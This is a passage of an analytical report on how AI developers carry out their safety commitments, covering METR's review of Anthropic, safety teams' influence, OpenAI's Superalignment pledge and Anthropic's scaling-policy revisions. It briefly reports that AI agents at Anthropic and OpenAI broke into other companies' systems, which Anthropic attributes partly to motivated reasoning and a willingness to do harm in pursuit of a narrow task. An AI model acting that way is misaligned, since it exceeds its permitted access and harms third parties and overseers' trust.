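Anthropic published its clearest account of its own failures on 31 August, before METR's October review. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the break-ins to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems (motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task). Anthropic had also written to Congress that the incidents were mainly the result of a misconfiguration and did not show misaligned goals, but it later withdrew that position. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei agreed the letter could have been handled better. The two explanations call for different repairs, because a company can fix a misconfigured test environment quickly, but misaligned behavior means that its training did not work as intended.

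On 15 October, Anthropic also announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. The change addressed the lack of access, but it was not a response to the findings of METR's October review, which had begun under the older terms.

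Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) learned less than METR did. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

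This is a reasonable concern, but it means the public now has to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so other scientists can reach their own conclusions. She thinks companies' current claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify, and that producing better evidence should come before auditing.

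### Records that come after the decision

Paperwork can accompany a policy that is ignored or one that is followed and fails. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a July 2026 paper that applies lessons from industrial disasters to AI, Kroll, Smart and colleagues warn against treating risk management as an end in itself. They say developers adopt some model auditing and documentation as rituals, without considering how these would lead to safe outcomes.

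They also describe an American healthcare system that used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients spent less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the system underestimated their needs. Its developers were concerned about bias and looked for it, but they missed this problem because they used cost to measure illness.

A safety document that a company writes after a release can satisfy a requirement to publish one, but it cannot have informed the decision to release. If the policy requires only a document, the company has complied, and the policy is a poor way to prevent harm. If the policy requires an assessment before release, an observer needs the test dates to tell whether the company complied. The company may have tested on time and written up the results late, as Google says it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, or it may have put together a justification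 after the release.

Kroll and colleagues recommend senior safety roles, rewards for persistent critics, serious self-examination after violations and near misses, and processes for tracing who was responsible for what. Traceable records would help an observer most here, because they show what staff knew when they made a decision. The other measures could become formalities if, for example, a company appoints a senior safety officer but holds the important meetings without them.

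### Questions for sorting a gap

1. If staff had carried out the policy perfectly, would the problem remain? If so, the gap is between means and ends, and stricter enforcement will not close it.
2. Did the safeguard operate everywhere the policy required, for the whole period? A missing monitor or filter is a gap between policy and practice, even if nobody knew about it.
3. Did the required work come before the decision it was supposed to inform? If it came later, check whether the policy demanded the work itself or only a record of it.
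4. How many known faults does the check catch? If nobody has measured this, a clean result cannot show that the policy works, and the observer should leave the question open.
5. What did the company do after it learned that the policy was failing? A prompt repair suggests an ordinary mistake. If the company instead kept citing the same check to reassure outsiders, it behaved as Meyer and Rowan would predict.

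## How to judge whether a safety team has real influence

A safety test can prevent harm only if someone acts on a bad result. The staff who run the tests usually do not decide whether to release a model, so an observer needs to know how much their findings influence the people who do. The team's size and quality are weak evidence of influence, because a company can hire excellent people and then ignore them.

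Most research on this question consists of interviews with staff who worked on "AI ethics" or "responsible AI", which covers problems such as bias and harmful content. Few of them worked on catastrophic risk. Most of the interviews also took place before 2024, so the studies partly describe an older kind of job. But frontier safety teams may also struggle to improve products they do not control, as these staff did.

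### What staff told researchers

*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on fieldwork and interviews with 17 people who handled ethics at large technology companies, formally or as a personal mission. Nearly all said that outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed, as Meyer and Rowan would expect. They had to respond to criticism of the industry's priorities while working within those priorities. For example, they kept discussing at their meetings how to get some measure of ethics into annual staff reviews, which rewarded revenue, launches and clicks.

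In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues applied the idea of decoupling directly. They interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff, and spent about 40 hours observing talks and conferences. Ethics staff described their colleagues as friendly and willing to help, but few of the ethics staff had the authority to require changes. They relied on personal relationships and tact. One staff member rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product.

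Persuasion worked with some teams and failed with others. Launch deadlines left little time for it, and numerical targets favored benefits that were easy to measure. Frequent reorganizations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, broke up the relationships it depended on. Individuals bore the risk of speaking up, especially those from marginalized backgrounds. Dave (a pseudonym) left a company where he had started the ethics work because he expected to be the one telling teams to cancel a launch and saw nothing to protect him if he did.

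Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but a team can hardly influence managers who do not know it exists.

For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 professionals at eight companies between February and July 2023. The interviewees had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Three months before a major launch, one was told, "It doesn't matter what you find", although the company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. Staff did best when they could present a concern as a matter of legal compliance or product quality, which they could not do with every concern.

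Ahlawat and colleagues also found evidence of real influence. Some companies required reviews in which named people approved each stage of a release, and ethics staff there could insist on essential changes before launch. These procedures gave staff a stronger position than persuasion alone, though they did not end disputes over who owned the product.

### What newer research adds

Ethics staff in these studies often saw product managers as the decision-makers. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 and surveyed 303 people in product roles. The managers mostly thought their job was to apply standards set by senior leaders. Some, usually at larger companies, assumed that another team had already checked whether a product was responsible. Ethics staff may therefore be waiting for action from managers who think the ethics review is already done.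 An observer who wants to know who can stop a launch should look to senior leaders.

The survey supports this. Respondents were more likely to report responsible practices if they also reported committed leaders, stated principles or a policy on generative AI. The largest association was between having a policy and doing adversarial testing, in which staff try to make a model misbehave. The odds of doing this testing were 14.44 times as high with a policy. Smith and colleagues' abstract describes some practices as "up to fourteen times more likely", which overstates the result because odds are not probabilities. Suppose that 5% of people without a policy did such testing:

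Odds without a policy = 5 / 95 ≈ 0.053

Odds with a policy = 0.053 × 14.44 ≈ 0.76

Probability with a policy = 0.76 / 1.76 ≈ 43%

In this example, people with a policy would be between eight and nine times as likely to test. That is still a large difference, but it does not show that the policy caused the testing, since a company that already tests its models has more reason to write a policy. Respondents reported on their own conduct, and many worked in industries such as retail and manufacturing. Google funded the research.

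### What the interviews cannot show

Frontier safety teams' results can trigger a written rule, such as a capability threshold, whereas the ethics staff in these studies often had no agreed standard to point to. A team testing for biological weapons risk may therefore have more influence than a fairness team had in 2022.

People also chose whether to take part. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Frustrated staff may be more willing to talk, which would make ethics teams look weaker than they are. But the people with the most serious complaints may be the most afraid to talk, which would have the opposite effect.

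Many of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed admitted knowing little about how product teams reached their final decisions, so their advice may sometimes have had effects they never heard about. Rejected advice doesn't show that an office is powerless, either. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that clients did not carry out, but lawyers and accountants could report the same.

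### A test for a symbolic office

An ethics office is merely symbolic if a company advertises it as promoting ethical values but it does not change what the company does. One test for such an office uses strategic contingency theory, which Hickson and colleagues proposed in 1971 to explain why some departments have more power than others. An office has power if it meets three conditions, at least to some degree:

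- It helps the organization to cope with uncertainty, such as how regulators will react to a product.
- The organization cannot easily replace it.
- It is central, meaning that other departments' work depends on it and the organization's main work would soon suffer if it stopped.

A safety team is central if the company can't release a product without its approval, but not if the company could dismiss the team and release the same products the next day. Google's external advisory council on AI ethics, announced in March 2019, was closer to the second case. Its unpaid members were to meet four times a year and give advice that product teams could ignore. Google dissolved the council after nine days because of criticism of its membership.

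The test works poorly for teams that study future risks. A group researching how to control models that do not exist yet could do valuable work even though no current release depends on it. For such a group, resources are better evidence than power over launches. Passing the test does not guarantee good conduct either. A powerful office may be too small to cover the whole company, may apply its rules only when convenient, or may help hide misconduct.

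An outsider can seldom observe these conditions directly. The following checks look for evidence of them.

| Check | Sign of influence | Sign of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Power to delay a release | The team objected to a particular launch, and the company waited | The company launched before the team had finished its review |
| Budget and compute | The team has a fixed share that it can use without asking | Executives refuse its requests despite a public pledge |
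| Access to information | Test results and launch plans reach the team before the decision | Staff learn of launches from friends on product teams |
| Who can overrule it | Executives must give the board written reasons | Executives can overrule it privately |
| What happens to dissenters | People who objected stay and keep their responsibilities | Critics leave and cannot speak freely |

If a safety team has never used its right to block releases, it is unclear how much influence that right gives it. Product teams may be fixing problems early because they expect a veto, or everyone may know that the team would never dare to block a release.

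OpenAI is the best company to try these checks on, because its former staff have spoken to reporters and some have testified in court. For the same reason, it may look worse than a company whose staff have stayed silent.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team's job was to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", where compute means the computing power used to train and run models.

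According to half a dozen anonymous sources in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn 2024), the team never received anything close to that share. It got much less in the company's quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for more. The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

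The size of OpenAI's shortfall is harder to determine because, according to one source, the company never told the team how to calculate the 20%. The table shows what the team would have received under each of the source's three possible readings, as a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

| Reading | Year 1 | Years 2 and 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20% | 20% each | 20% |
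| 20% in total, spread evenly | 5% | 5% each | 5% |
| 20% in total, mostly at the end | 1–2% | 1–2% each | 14–17% |

The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. If the magazine measured this against the same total, only the last reading fits. On that reading, OpenAI could say that most of the compute was not yet due when it disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year into the four-year period. But once disbanded, the team could not receive the rest.

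Sam Altman later described the pledge as covering safety work across the company. This looks like a change to the promise, because the original announcement had presented the compute and the new team together. Under the coding scheme used earlier, the pledge is broken if it was made to Superalignment. If it was made to safety work in general, it runs until July 2027 and is unobservable unless OpenAI publishes figures. It will also become easier to meet as the company buys more chips, because it covers only the compute secured by July 2023.

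The refused requests are better evidence of the team's influence than the percentage is. Chips may have been scarce throughout OpenAI, but a reserved share is only useful when chips are scarce. Superalignment had to ask for compute like any other team, and whether it got any depended on Sutskever. In November 2023 he voted with other directors to fire Altman. After Altman's return, Sutskever never came back to work at OpenAI, and Kahn's sources said nobody else on the team had enough standing to win arguments over compute. Five sources said access worsened after the dispute, while another said it had been a problem from the start. By either account, the team lacked the secure power that would have let it keep its share after losing its best advocate. It depended on one person's standing, much like the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed.

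### Who could delay a release

Superalignment's job was research, so it would be unfair to judge it by launches. OpenAI has had other bodies to review those. In May 2026 Rosie Campbell, a former member of its AGI readiness team, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most tasks.) She said Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model, the news site NeuronFeed reports. A safety body with power over its own company may be unable to stop a partner that already has the model from deploying it.

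Campbell also said that OpenAI became more focused on products while she worked there. She accepted under cross-examination that the company had probably needed significant funding, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Her testimony has advantages over the interview studies because she spoke under oath about a named company, whose lawyers could challenge her. But Musk's lawyers had an interest in showing that OpenAI had neglected safety.

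OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a four-person panel led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, has a stronger record. Fortune (2025) reports that it can halt the release of a model it finds unsafe. Lopatto and Field (2026) report in The Verge that Kolter testified at the same trial that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". These requests and OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 suggest that safety concerns can hold up a release there.

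Kolter has an obvious interest in presenting his committee as effective, and its requests for delays don't prove that OpenAI delayed anything. It would help to know which models were involved, how long OpenAI waited and what it changed in the meantime. If OpenAI would have postponed the models anyway, for example because of a software fault, the requests made no difference. Even so, the committee has used its power at least twice, which is more than outsiders know about most safety bodies.

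Although the committee had no laboratory and far fewer people than Superalignment, it was the body with power over releases, so comparing their staff numbers or compute would have been misleading. A safety or ethics office tends to gain power when regulators, customers or hard-to-replace employees insist on it. The committee had better outside support than Superalignment, which had depended on one senior employee. In October 2025, regulators in California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight part of their agreements with OpenAI over its new corporate structure.

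It is still unclear who can overrule the committee. A September 2026 letter to OpenAI, published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), describes the committee's public mandate as making recommendations to the board, which is weaker than authority to halt releases. The letter asks whether OpenAI has rejected any of those recommendations, and when the committee learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems. If the committee found out late, it lacked the information it needed to use its power to act.

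### What happened to critics

Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get compute. Another researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, left after losing trust in the company's leaders. Resignations like these are moderate evidence that internal critics had little effect, because an employee who got their way would have had less reason to resign publicly. But people also leave young companies because they are tired, rich or tempted by another offer.

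The terms on which people left are better evidence. Kahn reports that OpenAI made departing staff sign an agreement not to criticize the company or even acknowledge that the clause existed. Those who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. He also said OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares under it and was changing its paperwork.

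A threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out. Until former OpenAI staff knew they were free to speak, a lack of public complaints was almost no evidence that the company's safety teams were content. The same is true of any developer whose exit terms are secret. A more useful sign would be an employee who opposed a launch and still had the same responsibilities a year later.

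### Why closing a team is ambiguous

OpenAI has disbanded at least four teams whose work covered safety or the company's mission. After Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, it told the roughly 25 people still on the Superalignment team that it was moving them to other teams. It shut down the AGI readiness team later that year, Mission Alignment in February 2026, and the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, later in 2026.

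A company may close a safety team because it no longer wants the work done, or because it wants to spread the work across product and research groups so that safety staff can influence a model during its development. The interview studies offer some support for spreading the work, since ethics staff complained that product teams consulted them too late. Smith and colleagues also cite a 2022 study of German start-ups, in which ethical practices succeeded when people treated them as both an individual and a shared responsibility. But when the work is spread out, people may assume that somebody else is doing it, as Smith and colleagues found among product managers.

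OpenAI described a reorganization. Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that the company would fold Superalignment into its broader research. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they wanted to emphasize testing models in development much more than theoretical approaches to making future models safe. In effect, OpenAI was saying that it would continue some safety work but do less of what it had created Superalignment to do.

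A few kinds of evidence can help to distinguish the two possibilities.

| Evidence | If the work has spread | If the company has abandoned it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | They work on the same problems in teams the company can name | They move to unrelated work or leave |
| Responsibility | A named person must deliver each task | Nobody can say whose job it is |
| Resources | Budget and compute move with the work | Other projects absorb them |
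| Power to object | Another body takes over the right to review or block a release | The right lapses |
| Output | Tests and research continue a year later | They stop once existing projects finish |

Accurate headcounts can still mislead. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI once had about 30 people working on AGI safety and that about 16 remained by August 2024. Kolter testified in 2026 that about 200 people worked on safety at the company, and that other teams were doing some of the research of the Superalignment and AGI readiness teams. Both can be right, because Kolter's figure includes people who build guardrails for current products and investigate misuse. OpenAI may have expanded the safety work that its users notice while reducing research on more distant dangers. One would expect this from Meyer and Rowan's theory, but also because a company with many more users needs more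 people to protect them.

The evidence suggests that OpenAI abandoned most of the original Superalignment program but continued some of the research. The team's leaders left, it never received the compute it was promised, and the company announced different priorities.

OpenAI's Mission Alignment team is a weaker case than its name suggests. OpenAI created it in 2024 to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the company later moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Achiam has since left OpenAI. TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* reported that a spokesperson called the team's closure a routine reorganization and said the staff were doing similar work elsewhere, but could not say exactly where. TechCrunch's headline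 described the team as focused on safe and trustworthy AI, but the article also described its job as explaining the mission to the public and employees. If that was its main task, closing it removed little technical safety work.

The Preparedness team matters more, because Kolter said in May that it handled OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, the company moved safety back into its research organization in July, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, stayed to study AI that improves itself. The move could give safety staff earlier access to new models, but the executives responsible for making models more capable may now supervise the people who might recommend withholding those models.

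OpenAI's framework still requires tests against its thresholds, so its future system cards should show whether the company runs as many of these tests as it did before the split, whether it finishes them before each release, and who signs off on the results. If the tests become fewer or later while the framework stays the same, the company will have lost the capacity to carry out its policy.

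## How to test the theories against other explanations: Anthropic's pause commitment and OpenAI's shelved model

A company that drops or ignores a safety promise may have reasons unrelated to legitimacy or conflicting audiences. Suppose the restaurant's owner promises to close whenever the refrigerator fails, but stays open when it fails one Saturday. The owner might have feared losing customers to the place across the road, or found nobody to repair the refrigerator. Or the owner might have learned that chicken keeps safely on ice, stretched the rule by half an hour at a time until nobody remembered it, or never meant the promise at all.

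The same broken promise can have different causes. Anyone who considers only Meyer and Rowan's theory and Brunsson's will find support for them in almost any broken promise, so a fair test has to include rival explanations.

### What each explanation predicts

Evidence favors explanation A over explanation B only if it is more likely under A:

Odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence given A) / P(evidence given B)

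A company might drop a promise because competition forced it to, or because it had made the promise for show. If dropping the promise is 80% likely under both explanations (the percentages here are invented), the drop favors neither. But if every rival then accepted the same rule, a company that competition had forced to retreat might be 70% likely to restore its promise, compared with 20% for one that had promised for show. Restoring the promise would then turn even odds into 3.5 to 1 in favor of competition.

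| Explanation | What it predicts that most of the others do not |
|---|---|
| Competition | The company keeps promises it can afford alone, and restores the expensive ones if rivals accept them too |
| Inability | The company would miss the promise even if it had no rivals |
| Honest revision | Changes follow new safety findings, and some make the policy stricter |
| Drift | Many small relaxations build on one another, and nobody inside sees a break |
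| Deception | Private records show that leaders did not intend to keep the promise when they made it |
| Decoupling | The policy stays in place, and staff follow it mainly where outsiders can see |
| Organized hypocrisy | The promise calms an audience, and the company does less as a result |

The idea of drift comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. For years engineers had recorded erosion in the seals of the shuttle's rocket boosters, and each safe flight made the erosion look more acceptable. Eventually the burden of proof shifted from those who wanted to launch to those urging caution, who had to prove that a launch was unsafe. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. It doesn't require bad faith, since the engineers and managers who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe.

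Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that the conditions for such drift exist at AI developers: pressure to release products, false confidence from past success, internal divisions that keep warnings from decision-makers, and weak independent oversight. They concede that researchers' departures and repeated policy revisions could equally come from organizations that are learning. To tell the two apart, they suggest checking what prompts each revision. If a company is learning, revisions should follow new safety information. If its standards are drifting, revisions should follow competitive events, the language should become more permissive, and provisions about rivals should become more entrenched.

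### Seventeen companies under similar pressure

Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, in *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (2012), show why a single explanation is unlikely to fit every company. They studied the social responsibility policies of 17 multinationals in seven industries. Within each industry, they compared companies that carried out their policies consistently with companies that did not. They conducted 359 interviews, 169 with executives and 190 with outsiders such as campaigners, regulators and unions.

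The companies had made similar formal commitments. All 17 had published a code of ethics, and 16 had joined the UN Global Compact, a voluntary pledge of responsible conduct. The one that had not joined was among the best at putting its policy into practice.

The researchers scored each company on four conditions: how easily it could hide a failure, whether outsiders agreed on what they wanted, whether its managers agreed with one another, and whether its executives saw social responsibility more as a business opportunity or as a way to reduce risk. They found two combinations of these conditions associated with decoupling and two associated with implementation.

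- **Evasive decoupling:** The company could hide its failures, its executives thought mainly of reducing risk, and its managers disagreed. In all three companies of this kind, the responsible unit belonged to communications or corporate relations.
- **Emergent decoupling:** Outsiders wanted different things and managers disagreed, so local staff improvised. Nobody at headquarters set out to deceive anyone. At one company, a campaigner who had visited its factories in China found that headquarters knew too little about conditions there.
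- **Strategic implementation:** The company could have hidden its failures, but its executives saw opportunities in earning outsiders' trust.
- **Routine implementation:** Outsiders disagreed about what the company owed society, but its managers agreed among themselves.

Two of the food companies could hide their failures equally easily, yet one evaded its policy and the other carried it out. This is a problem for any theory that explains gaps between policy and practice by outside pressure alone. Conflicting demands, which are central to Brunsson's account, led to decoupling only when managers were also divided.

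The study has limits. Crilly and colleagues chose the companies because their conduct differed, did the interviews between 2005 and 2007, and found that their two routes accounted for only 58% of the decoupling they measured. One bank had the profile of a strategic implementer but a mediocre record, apparently because it had adopted its policy only recently. A gap between policy and practice at a young AI company could likewise exist because staff have not finished carrying out the policy.

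AI developers most resemble the food companies and banks in this study, which could hide their practices and faced outsiders who disagreed with one another. Among those companies, the differences that mattered were internal. Anthropic's leaders present safety as an advantage in recruiting and in winning trust, which fits strategic implementation. OpenAI's leaders were divided enough in November 2023 for its board to fire Sam Altman, which fits emergent decoupling better. Placing either company with confidence would require interviews like those of Crilly and colleagues.

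### Anthropic's promise and its way out

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, matched levels of model ability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, the company would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund quote Anthropic's example, in which a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and in which AI would help with defense. The second version, in October 2024, broadened the exception to cover cases where another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic then lowered its own safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk and make a serious effort to persuade the US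 government to regulate.

The broader clause was much easier to trigger. The kind of emergency described in the first version might never happen, but in a close race there is often a rival with similar models and weaker safeguards. From October 2024, the pause commitment depended on what other companies did, though many people outside Anthropic still thought it was firm.

Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, was a full rewrite.

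| | What version 3.0 did |
|---|---|
| Removed | The pause commitment; the safeguards specified for more than one level ahead; the unilateral promise to protect model weights against state-level thieves; the duty to argue in detail that misalignment risks were acceptable once a model could replace an entry-level researcher |
| Kept | ASL-3 protections against help with chemical and biological weapons, including filters, access controls and security; the compliance officer and the channel for reporting violations |
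| Added | Regular Risk Reports; a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but nonbinding goals; a new category for sabotage by AI models; a promise to try to match a rival's better safeguards if the cost is comparable |

Before version 3.0, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals lagged. It now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if other companies strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Version 3.0 presents the stronger safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry.

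By April, Anthropic reported that it had met two of the roadmap's goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Both goals were activities rather than results, which Meyer and Rowan listed as a sign of decoupling. But Anthropic then replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for the projects, which a company interested only in appearances would have had less reason to do.

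### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time the trials ended. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, Anthropic might be unable to build the strongest safeguards without collective action. It cited a report in which the research organization RAND judged the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

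Anthropic also considered defining the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but decided that this would defeat the policy's purpose. Loose definitions would have been means–ends decoupling, and would probably have drawn less criticism than dropping the pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also argued that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. This incentive could have operated two weeks before the rewrite, when Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. The company admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. Nothing shows that the decision was wrong. But if Karnofsky is right about the incentive, Anthropic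 should report bad news more readily now that the consequences are smaller. The August Risk Report, in which the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters, is some evidence that it is doing so.

Karnofsky also thought that a company cannot specify in advance when a pause would help. He expected that a pause by Anthropic alone would make it look alarmist and encourage its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that anyone who does not want to make a binding commitment can argue that they don't know enough. The argument could still be right, but an observer would hear it both from a company that had learned something and from one that had found its promise inconvenient.

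### What staff had told outsiders

Critics had evidence that Anthropic's staff had described the policy as firmer than it turned out to be. In a public exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance, like Ulysses tied to the mast. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect the company's models from state-backed hackers.

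After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move. Sam Bowman, also of Anthropic, said the company had misjudged how favorable the environment for policy and coordination would be. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable for breaking a promise.

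Hubinger's comments are the better evidence because anyone can read them. Habryka's account of private conversations relies on one critic's memory, though Mowshowitz quotes a similar complaint from Ruben Bloom. Bloom says that staff reassured him in 2022 with a commitment not to push the frontier of AI capabilities, but later abandoned that commitment and reassured people with the scaling policy.

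These accounts do not prove deception. The escape clause was public, and Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that the policy would force Anthropic to pause, so he probably believed what he said. To prove it, a critic would need records from 2023 or 2024 showing that Anthropic's leaders already expected to withdraw the commitment when it became a burden.

Williams and Freund had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, which is partly why its withdrawal of the pause commitment worried them less than it worried others. They preferred an open withdrawal to keeping the promise and invoking the escape clause, since a company that relies on such a clause has a reason to argue that its added risk is small even when it isn't. They were more worried that other companies would copy Anthropic in weakening their commitments but not in adopting the new reports.

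They also pointed out that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should press harder for regulation, and in early 2026 they judged that it was doing less than its own reasoning required. This helps test the competition explanation, because a company held back only by its rivals should want a law that binds all of them. Since then, Anthropic has supported stronger state laws, and Amodei has proposed federal rules that would bind his own company. The leaked draft bill is the main evidence against the competition explanation.

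In 2024, some critics predicted that AI companies would discard their scaling policies once these became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would abandon any developer that did not maximize profit. They were right about the pause commitment, but they also expected the companies to resist outside constraints, which fits Anthropic's lobbying less well.

### Did the policy drift?

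Anthropic's log of changes makes it possible to try the test that Barkett and colleagues propose.

| Version | Main change | Direction | What it followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Six months between rounds of tests instead of three; broader escape clause | Looser | A missed deadline (the interval); concern about rivals (the clause) |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for weapons development; more detail on thresholds for AI research | Stricter | No event that Anthropic named |
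| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser | ASL-3 came into force the same month |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No pause commitment; new reports and roadmap | Both | Inconclusive tests, politics and rivals |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research; freedom to pause stated openly | Little change | Readers' questions |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review | Stricter | No event that Anthropic named |
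| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Unclear | A wish to track the threat more closely |

Some of this looks like drift. The provision about rivals began as an emergency exception and became the basis of the whole policy. Version 2.2 relaxed a security requirement in the same month that the requirement took effect. Mowshowitz complains that the requirements changed somewhat when they were inconvenient.

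Drifting organizations tend to weaken outside oversight, but Anthropic increased it in 2026. The people involved in drift also don't notice it, whereas Anthropic announced version 3.0, argued for it and accepted the criticism. Drift therefore explains the small relaxations of 2024 and 2025 better than the large change of 2026.

The test also has a weakness. Anthropic learned between 2023 and 2026 that governments would not act as quickly as it had hoped. Because this lesson is not safety information, a company that revises its policy in response will look as though it is reacting to competition. Anthropic was reacting to both the lesson and competition.

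Inability explains less than Anthropic's reasons suggest. The company had promised to build the safeguards or to pause. It may well have been unable to build the strongest safeguards, but it could always have paused, just as the restaurant's owner could have closed even if nobody could repair the refrigerator. A pause was unattractive because rivals might move ahead, so this part of the explanation depends on competition.

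### Other companies' clauses about competitors

OpenAI adopted its own clause in April 2025, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), the company would first confirm that the risk had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and it would keep its safeguards "more protective". Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the same update stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

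Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its own adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's 2025 framework instead set thresholds by whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so a dangerous ability counts for less once other tools provide it, even if every rival is careful. These were early versions, and the Future of Life Institute has since found that all four companies weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally.

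OpenAI's condition is stronger than it may look, because the company must tell the public when it uses the clause. But a promise to stay more protective than a rival sets a minimum that can fall with the rival's safeguards. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI is at 8. If a rival releases a dangerous model at 4, OpenAI could go down to 5. If the rival then falls to 2, OpenAI could go down to 3. A rival with a similar clause may also be able to cite OpenAI's reduction to justify its own next reduction.

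Competition explains these clauses better than decoupling does, because a company that expects to ignore a rule has little need to write an exception to it. A written exception suggests that someone at the company, perhaps a lawyer, thought the rule might be binding. A concern for legitimacy may still have influenced how companies presented the exceptions. Anthropic, for example, put its exception in a footnote, according to Williams and Freund.

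### OpenAI's shelved model

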